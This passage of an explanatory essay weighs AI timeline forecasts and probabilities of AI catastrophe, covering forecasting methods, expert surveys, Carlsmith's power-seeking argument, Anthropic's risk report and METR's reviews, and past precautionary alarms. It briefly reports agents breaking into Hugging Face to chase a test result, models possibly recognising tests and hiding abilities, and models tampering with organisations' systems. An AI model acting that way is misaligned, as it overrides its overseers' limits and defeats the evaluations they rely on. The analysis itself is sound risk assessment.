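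Their main reason was a report by METR, which had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, and the public version of METR's report leaves out some of the key evidence.

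Combining the 1.9 and the 80% gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. Good forecasters change their minds when they learn something surprising, so the revision isn't a fault in itself. But the surprise depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If the true figure were 1.1, there would be hardly any speed-up to explain.

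The new forecast will also be hard to score. It assumes that companies don't deliberately slow down much, but several have said they want to slow down. Its criterion is what a company would prefer, which outsiders can't observe.

### Four forecasting methods and how they go wrong

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. Language models did most of the drafting, which the human researchers directed and checked.

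Experts know the technology, but their answers to surveys depend heavily on the question. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that hardly seems enough to explain the 69-year gap. Self-selection also skews surveys, and some evidence suggests that people tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked.

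Prediction markets and forecasting websites combine many people's estimates and reflect news within days. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A forecasting question needs a criterion that somebody can check, so it usually describes an easier target than most people have in mind, which makes the date earlier. Markets also work poorly for distant events, because few people want to tie up money for 20 years, and a rich participant can move the price when few others are trading.

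Readers can now ask an AI for a forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best humans, but changed his mind a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he now works with a company that sells AI forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI matches top humans on ordinary questions, but says that nobody yet knows how quickly its accuracy falls on unusual ones. An AI forecast is therefore an easy way to get a second opinion on next year's revenue figures, but there is much less evidence that it can help with questions about the fate of humanity.

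Trend extrapolation extends a line from past measurements. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software task that AI could complete in half of its attempts doubled about every seven months. At that rate, going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks takes about three years. If the doubling time is four months, which Kokotajlo considered likely in April, it takes less than two. The method has done well recently, but it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and companies may train models to do well on the tests people watch.

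Models based on computing power start with the amount of computation that might be enough for human-level AI, often an estimate of what the brain does. The forecaster then estimates how quickly chips, spending and training methods will improve to find the year when the available computation reaches that amount. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model gave a median of about 2050, while updated versions give about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of thousands or more. If available computing power grows fivefold a year, a thousandfold error moves the date by about four years, but if it doubles every two years, the same error moves the date by about 20 years. Nobody knows whether matching the brain's computation would be enough for human-level AI.

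Forecasts from surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues find significant. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people behind these forecasts all watch many of the same measurements.

In an August 2026 audit, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa collected public data on 62 AI systems. Only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR measurement of task length, and 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR. Costa chose the systems himself, so the percentages might differ in a complete list, but anyone relating computing power to task length would face the same shortage of measurements.

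A change of test can also make AI progress appear to speed up. METR introduced a new version of its task-length measurement in January 2026. For the seven systems measured on both versions, Costa found that each doubling on the old one corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A steady seven-month doubling time on the old version would therefore appear as just under six months on the new one. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave the new version's faster trend as one reason for their earlier forecast dates. The new version may be more accurate, and seven systems are too few to be sure of the size of the effect, but readers can check whether a reported acceleration spans a change of test.

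### How much a good record is worth

A forecaster who has predicted AI test scores accurately is worth listening to about next year's test scores. But ten successful forecasts may be little more evidence than one, because in a period of fast progress, someone who always expects fast progress will be right about mathematics, programming and reading all at once. A reader can distinguish insight from a fixed attitude by looking for cases where the forecaster expected slow progress and was right. Todd's forecast of little effect on the economy is one example.

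The record is less useful when a forecast depends on people as well as machines. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: an AI with some ability exists, people use it widely, and society changes measurably. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to become much more productive, though AI is spreading faster. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A warning of catastrophe usually adds claims about what governments, companies and attackers will do, and "AI 2027" did worst on claims of this kind.

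The Forecasting Research Institute used the 2022 tournament to test whether short-range accuracy helps in choosing between long-range views. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so the more accurate forecasters didn't favor either high or low estimates. More questions resolve in 2030, which will show whether accuracy over eight years is more informative.

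Until then, readers can ask anyone who makes a long-range claim for a forecast that follows from the same reasoning but can be checked within a year. If AI is speeding up its own development as much as Lifland and colleagues think, Anthropic's models should keep improving at roughly the new rate through the first half of 2027, and METR could check that. A sceptic who expects the acceleration to fade should be willing to say by what date, and how slow progress would have to be to show that it had.

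## Checking a probability of catastrophe

No forecaster can build up a track record on human extinction, so readers can't use one to judge a claim that AI has "a 10% chance" of killing everyone. They can still find out what the number means, compare it with other people's estimates, and examine the argument behind it.

### What the number refers to

Some probabilities are frequencies. An insurer who gives a driver a 10% chance of an accident next year has counted accidents among similar drivers.

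Other probabilities come from a model. No asteroid has ever destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. From physics and nuclear weapons test data, they can also work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests worldwide. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) treats asteroids as an exception among existential risks because an impact is a purely physical event.

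A probability can also be a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should be equally happy with a ticket that pays out if the event happens and a ticket that pays the same amount if they draw a red ball from a bag of 10 red and 90 white balls. Nearly every p(doom) in the news is a degree of belief.

Listeners may take a probability of catastrophe for something firmer than it is. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that when the head of alignment science at an AI company says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. That is a good reason for speakers to say where their number comes from, but a weaker reason to avoid numbers, because "a serious risk" is as vague as "serious possibility", which Sherman Kent's colleagues interpreted in very different ways.

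People also mean different things by "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, and gives 46% for Paul Christiano. Christiano published that figure in a 2023 post as the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die within those ten years at 20%. His 46% and another person's estimate of extinction are therefore probabilities of different events.

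The probability also depends on what people do to prevent a catastrophe. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay commented that if we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of a deadly impact would be about zero, but we would still need to deflect asteroids. Someone who gives a low p(doom) may likewise be assuming that governments and companies will take strong precautions. It helps to write down the event, the period, the cause, and the assumed precautions beside any p(doom).

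### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to governments basing policy on such estimates, though not to people making them. A government has to justify the burdens it imposes on people, and in their view a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

1. **Induction**, or counting similar past cases. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these reveals much about whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.
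2. **Deduction** from a reliable theory. Forecasts based on the brain's computation are an attempt at this, but their assumptions are shaky and they don't address loss of control.
3. **Subjective judgement**, which the forecaster backs with a good record instead of an explanation. But if somebody who is excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it, because skill at one doesn't carry over to the other.

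They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, partly because of self-selection, which they think affects forecasters as well as AI researchers. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the upper end of the range.

The usual reply is that a government's decisions imply a probability even if it declines to state one. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster costing $100 trillion. A government that accepts those figures, weighs only the expected costs, and still rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were below about 1 in 50,000.

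Narayanan and Kapoor make judgements of this kind too. They advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Past cases support this claim about probability no better than they support a p(doom). They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and another commenter asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. They leave aside why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a danger on everybody else would put the burden on the companies.

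Their essay gives good reasons to put little weight on a bare number, but much less reason to think the risk is low, since an unreliable estimate can also be too low.

### Why a track record cannot settle it

Imagine two forecasters who answer the same questions about rare events. One always says 1% and the other always says 10%. Their Brier penalties on each question are as follows.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
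|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 |

A common rule of thumb is to trust a gap between two average scores once it reaches twice its standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts it. If 1% is the right figure, the 1% forecaster does better by an average of 0.0081 per question. The standard error is the standard deviation of the gap on a single question, about 0.018, divided by the square root of the number of questions. Twice the standard error falls to 0.0081 after about 20 questions.

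If 10% is right, the forecaster who said 10% does better by the same 0.0081. But the standard deviation is three times as large, because the events happen more often and each one changes the scores a lot. It then takes about 180 questions to tell the two forecasters apart.

Twenty questions is an optimistic number. If each event has a 1% chance, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 will happen. If each has a 10% chance, there is still a 12% chance that none will. So if none happens, the evidence favours a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 10% by about 7 to 1, which is useful but not conclusive.

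Narayanan and Kapoor consider a harder test, in which one forecaster gives the true probability of every event and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that you would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first gets the better Brier score. The number is this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, about 120,000 would be enough by the two-standard-error rule, or about 1,200 if every event had a true chance below 1%.

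All these totals assume comparable questions with known answers, and extinction supplies none.

### Who answered, and what the question said

Surveys at least show whether an estimate is unusual. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports an autumn 2023 survey of researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The 2,778 participants were 15% of those contacted. The team randomly assigned many participants one of three questions about extinction.

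| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes only one way the outcome in the first could happen, so its probability can't be higher. Yet the median answer was twice as high, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine. The common claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance is true only for the second question. Across the three questions, the share ranged from 41% to 51%. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers, so the often quoted "16%" is higher than most respondents'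 own estimates.

Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates gave estimates that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers worded the question. They gave much lower estimates when the question included the odds of other unlikely events.

Nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond would have said. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about its future. Respondents who had thought more about the risks also tended to give higher probabilities. That could be because thinking about the subject makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more. Researchers who publish in machine learning also may not have studied the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of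 them had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had fewer participants, but they had months to argue with each other. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The AI specialists' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about eight times lower, and three quarters of them said 1% or less. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for the specialists and about 2% for the superforecasters. The choice of definition therefore affected the medians roughly as much as the choice of who answered.

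Debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer, even though participants could win money for persuading others. It isn't obvious which group to believe. Superforecasters know how to avoid common errors, but the specialists were less surprised by how quickly AI went on to improve. Fast progress makes some steps towards disaster more likely, but it doesn't show that the specialists were right about the later steps.

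The Harvard poll of March 2026 can't update any of these figures. Its audience was self-selected, and Kestin and Soares point out that their question asked respondents to suppose that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which the 2023 question it was based on did not.

### Checking the argument one premise at a time

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments for 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument depended on at least one unstated premise. Guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly differed in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do today and agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover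 from a failure.

The guests on one podcast don't represent all experts, and the models had to infer the missing premises, although human coders checked a sample. Still, the result suggests asking two people who disagree about p(doom) which future event each expects and the other doesn't, because arguing about last month's test results probably won't settle much.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, breaks the argument that a disaster could happen by 2070 into six steps. Carlsmith's probability estimate for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

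| Step | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
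| Some of them permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Treating the first two steps as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives almost the same figure, 9.9%. Someone who thinks alignment will probably be manageable might instead cut the third step to 10%, which lowers the original 5.1% to 1.3%. In either case, readers can see which steps are in dispute, and evidence about those steps can then change the estimate.

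Multiplying the probabilities of each step can give too low a result, a well-known problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step more than about 90%, even when the case for it is strong, and ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%. They also forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. AI disempowering humanity may sound very unlikely today, but it would sound much less unlikely if misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage. The product also covers only one route to disaster, and leaves out, for instance, a person using an obedient AI to make a weapon.

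The same weakness can make the risk look too high. If someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each an 80% chance, the product is 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of doom. It helps to do the calculation in both directions. If listing the steps to disaster gives a 5% chance of doom and listing the steps to safety gives 74%, the result depends mostly on the choice of list, and neither number deserves much trust.

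### Following an objection to its reply

Timothy Gowers's October essay shows how a non-specialist can begin to work through the premises. Gowers had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety, and said he was not joining as an expert. He admits that he had put off reading about the risk because he might have to act on what he found. Other readers may also want the conclusion to be false, which is a bias even if they have no financial interest in it.

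His main objection in January 2025 was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us, and that it was far from clear that AI has any. The argument has gone through several rounds since people first raised this objection. Most of the steps below come from two pages by AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey.

1. The first reply is that an AI doesn't need feelings to be dangerous. It only has to behave as if it were pursuing a goal. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that such systems are commercially valuable, and that training may produce them even if nobody intends it to.
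2. A critic can accept this and answer that a goal needn't be a harmful one. AI Impacts lists this among its counterarguments.
3. The next reply is that developers have no dependable way to specify what humans value, and that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals could still do enormous harm.
4. One commenter on the list answered that today's models have learned a good deal about human motives from human writing, and that developers then train them to be helpful assistants.
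5. The obvious rejoinder is that a system can know what people want without acting on it. A confidence trickster understands people very well.

By the fifth step, the dispute is about whether training gives models the aims developers intend, and researchers can gather evidence on that. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are relevant because they pursued a test result in a way nobody wanted. The break-in doesn't show that a more capable system would go as far as killing people. Gowers writes that he didn't know some of the incident's more disturbing details when he began his essay.

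Analogies should be checked in the same way. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that to learn what it is like not to be the apex intelligence, you should "go ask a chicken". AI Impacts responds to this kind of argument that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't dominate them, and that humans may owe their power to culture and communication rather than individual brains. Supporters of the analogy can answer that AI systems also communicate, and can copy what they have learned exactly. The analogy can't settle this disagreement, so both sides need evidence about AI.

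Gowers also shows why people use such uncertain numbers. If mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The multiplication is correct, but nobody knows how to measure a reduction of 0.1%. Even a reduction a tenth that size would save an expected 800,000 lives, so anyone who uses this argument should explain how the work would lower the risk at all.

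### How other fields state and limit risk

Disaster planners often divide a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a flood, these are the chance that the river overflows, the homes in its path, and the share of those homes that the water would destroy. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) applies this division to AI and finds the hazard poorly specified. In one common scenario, AI helps someone design a deadly virus. The direct hazard is then the virus, and virologists know more than AI researchers about whether it is possible.

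Benthall adds that if people could eventually design the virus anyway, AI only makes it arrive sooner, so worried governments should invest in public health. That is sensible advice whatever one thinks of AI, but an earlier virus leaves less time to prepare, so the role of AI still matters. The framework also fits floods better than a misaligned AI, because a misaligned AI, unlike a flood, can search for gaps in the defenses against it.

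Climate scientists separate how likely something is from how sure they are of that judgement. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "unlikely" means 33% or less. A second scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. On these scales, "a 10% chance of extinction" would be something like "unlikely, with low confidence". A 10% chance of rain from a good weather service has much the same likelihood but far higher confidence. Low confidence means that new evidence could move the estimate a long way in either direction, not that the probability is lower.

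Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggests that an industrial activity should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and treats about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. To compare a p(doom) with these figures, you have to convert it to a yearly risk. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, because a 99% chance of surviving each year gives about a 90% chance of surviving all ten.

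| Estimate | Average risk per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | About 1 in 95 | About 100 times the limit |
| Tournament's AI specialists: 3% by 2100 | About 1 in 2,600 | About 4 times the limit |
| Tournament's superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 | About half the limit |

If the 10% is anywhere near right, AI is far riskier than Britain would tolerate from a chemical plant. Even the superforecasters' figure is about 50 times the level considered broadly acceptable. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers base their estimates for a chemical plant partly on records of how often valves and pumps fail, while the AI figures are degrees of belief. The risk from AI also probably isn't spread evenly over the years. And the limit concerns one person's chance of death, whereas regulators usually demand lower odds for accidents that kill many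 people at once.

### A company's safety case and its reviewers

Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator then looks for flaws in it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't generally make structured claims that others could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

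Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) provides part of a safety case. *making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three dangers it covers as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment chapter makes eight numbered claims and then describes its own limitations. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, because of recent security incidents involving its models.

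A reader without technical training can check how the claims fit together. Anthropic's third claim is that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It gives four supporting reasons, and rates the danger on each as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they don't all fail together. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaved well only when it noticed a test, more than one of the four reasons could fail at once.

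In October METR published an outside review of this chapter, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Like Anthropic, the reviewers thought the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities, giving less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

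The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, it will rise as the models improve, unless safeguards improve too.

The reviewers state the review's limits at the top. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the process. METR had much more access for the chapter on automated research, including a large amount of other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

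A judgement of "low" in these reviews is compatible with a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, though a sceptic might quote it as a rebuttal. METR was judging models that existed in July 2026, while most of the 10% concerns models that nobody has built yet.

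## Deciding what to do before the evidence is complete

After these checks, a reader may know only that the chance of disaster is between 1% and 10%. That can be enough to act on, because how likely a danger is and what it justifies are separate questions. It makes sense to ignore a 3% chance of rain, but not to board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing. People who dislike a proposed remedy, such as a pause in AI development, sometimes confuse these questions and start to doubt the danger itself.

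### The threshold for acting

A measure is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the disaster multiplied by the loss the measure would prevent. Suppose the disaster would cause a loss of $100 million, and a measure that costs $1 million halves the expected loss. The measure then prevents an expected loss of $50 million times the probability of the disaster, so it is worth taking if that probability is above 1/50, or 2%.

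threshold = cost ÷ (loss × share of the danger removed)

| Cost | Loss | Share removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% |

A tenfold error in any of the three inputs changes the threshold by a factor of ten. People who give warnings tend to talk about the loss, and their opponents tend to talk about the cost. The share of the danger that the action would remove gets less attention and is often the hardest to estimate. For example, a pause might remove very little of the danger if rival companies ignored it.

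The threshold also shows whether a disagreement about probability matters. If the threshold is 2%, someone who estimates 10% should act and someone who estimates 1% should not. If it is 0.2%, both should act, and if it is 20%, neither should.

Anyone who follows this rule will often take precautions against disasters that never happen. If the threshold is 2% and the probability of disaster is 3%, the precaution is worth taking, even though 97 times in 100 no disaster would have happened without it. The economist Talbot Page applied similar reasoning to environmental risks in 1978. According to the National Academies, Page argued that if the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, "at least a reasonable doubt" may be enough to justify action, even when harm is less likely than not.

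### Pascal's mugging

The rule gives strange results when the loss is enormous and the probability tiny. Suppose a stranger asks you for £10 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. You think the chance that he can do it is one in a trillion. The expected loss is one life, which is worth far more than £10, so you should apparently pay. If you lower your estimate, he can threaten more people. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth betting on.

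One reply is that the threat becomes less believable as the number of supposed victims grows. Hardly anyone is ever in a position to decide the fate of a trillion people, so you are very unlikely to be. This reply works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises. Another reply is that paying might cause the deaths instead of preventing them, and without evidence either way the two possibilities roughly cancel out.

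Others would ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But a thousand separate dangers just below the cut-off add up to a risk of nearly one in a thousand. Limiting how much any outcome can count also blocks the mugging, but it implies that, beyond some point, twice as many deaths are hardly worse. Some philosophers accept the original conclusion because they find every way of avoiding it worse, and no reply has won general agreement.

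Most warnings about AI don't depend on such tiny probabilities. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is large enough to take seriously without unusual reasoning. The problem does arise when someone argues that a small donation would cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion, because nobody could distinguish that reduction from no change or a slight increase.

### Precautions that cause harm

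In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

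Vaccination looked like a reasonable gamble. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, it was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%.

The epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million vaccinations because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, roughly doubling the programme's cost to about $225 million. At that cost, the threshold would have been nearer 12%, not counting the deaths.

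The cost of a measure should therefore include the harm it might do. In the first row of the table, a 1% chance that the measure causes a loss of 100 adds 1 to the cost and raises the threshold from 2% to 4%. *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (Hansen, Krauss and Tickner, 2008) concludes that such side effects are a reason to choose precautions carefully rather than reject them.

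A partial measure is sometimes better than acting fully or doing nothing. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal, so US regulators did not ban them. In 1978 they ordered bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the reaction that forms those substances.

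### Irreversible choices on both sides

*Precautions & nature* quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Without the word "cost-effective", the principle would justify any measure.

Restricting AI and not restricting it can both cause irreversible harm. A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, but people could die if a pause delays a cure, and a government may keep emergency powers long after the emergency. If better evidence is likely soon, an irreversible step has to be better than both doing nothing and waiting for that evidence. A pause set to end after six months is easier to justify than a permanent ban, provided six months is long enough to learn something.

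### How past alarms turned out

Hansen and Tickner, writing for the European Environment Agency, looked for cases where governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. They collected 88 alleged examples from books, articles, websites and interviews, mostly about health and the environment. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed rules and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger was not real.

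| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| Scientists still don't know | 32 |
| No government regulated | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution would have created or did create another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four were swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but apparently by a mechanism that doesn't work in people.

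Four out of 88 isn't the rate at which alarms turn out to be false. The study leaves the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism out of the four because no government restricted the vaccine, even though fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the researchers called many uncertain risks "real", sometimes by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. The list was also unusual because it contained only warnings that somebody had already dismissed.

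Allan Mazur's sample is better for estimating a base rate because he took 31 public controversies about health from 1948 to 1971, regardless of what people had concluded about them. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings were more often valid if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution rather than from officials or campaigners, and if they appeared when few other alarms were in the news. Efforts to attract extra coverage were not linked to whether a warning was valid.

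By those signs, a resignation post during a wave of AI news would be a weak warning. But so would Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, which Mazur discusses as a complication. Neither study covers threats to human survival, so the record is mainly useful for rebutting both the claim that alarms nearly always prove false and the claim that they nearly always prove true.

### Was the millennium bug a false alarm?

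Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) recalls fears of power cuts, failing water supplies and vanished bank records. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and almost nothing serious happened.

In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the spending on Y2K preparations necessary. The committee had been urging organisations to prepare since 1998, so it was partly judging its own advice. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), Quiggin judged most of the worldwide spending unproductive or misdirected. He also had an interest, because he had predicted before 2000 that little would go wrong.

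The sceptics' best evidence is that countries and small businesses that did little to prepare also escaped serious trouble. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that software companies sent fixes worldwide, which protected people who had not prepared. The Senate committee adds that many repairs abroad came in the last two months of 1999.

Repairs can't explain everything, though. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of the chips built into other equipment to fail. Tests in late 1999 suggested the figure was 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. That part of the alarm was wrong, and people found out by testing before the deadline.

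Quiggin's *Y2K* recommends "fix on failure" for most systems, which means repairing them when they go wrong, but not for critical systems that depend on exact timing. Fix on failure works if people notice the failure quickly and can reverse it. According to Gulf Times, a video shop charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years, an obvious mistake that the shop could cancel. But in Britain, a computer system used by nine hospitals gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and nobody noticed until a health visitor saw an unusual number of affected babies.

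So the repairs were probably worthwhile for hospitals and banks, but checking microwave ovens was a waste. Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was wasted, because hardly anyone compared similar organisations that had and had not made repairs. Advocates of AI precautions could avoid the same dispute by deciding beforehand how to measure whether the precautions worked.

### The evidence dilemma

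Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Deciding now how to respond to a possible future result can ease the dilemma. In an "if-then" commitment, a developer might promise not to release a model without certain safeguards if tests show it can help a beginner make a biological weapon. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models improve, although most such efforts remain voluntary.

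These commitments depend on tests that detect the danger. If a model recognises a test and hides an ability, the safeguards might never take effect. A sensible commitment would also cover what happens if the test becomes unreliable.

Governments can also start with measures that produce evidence, such as giving outside evaluators access to AI systems or requiring reports of serious incidents. These measures cost much less than a long pause, and the evidence is useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

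### Four questions for an urgent appeal

1. **What does the deadline rest on?** It may be a fixed date, such as an election, or a forecast that could be wrong by years. A closing window may also be just a sales technique.
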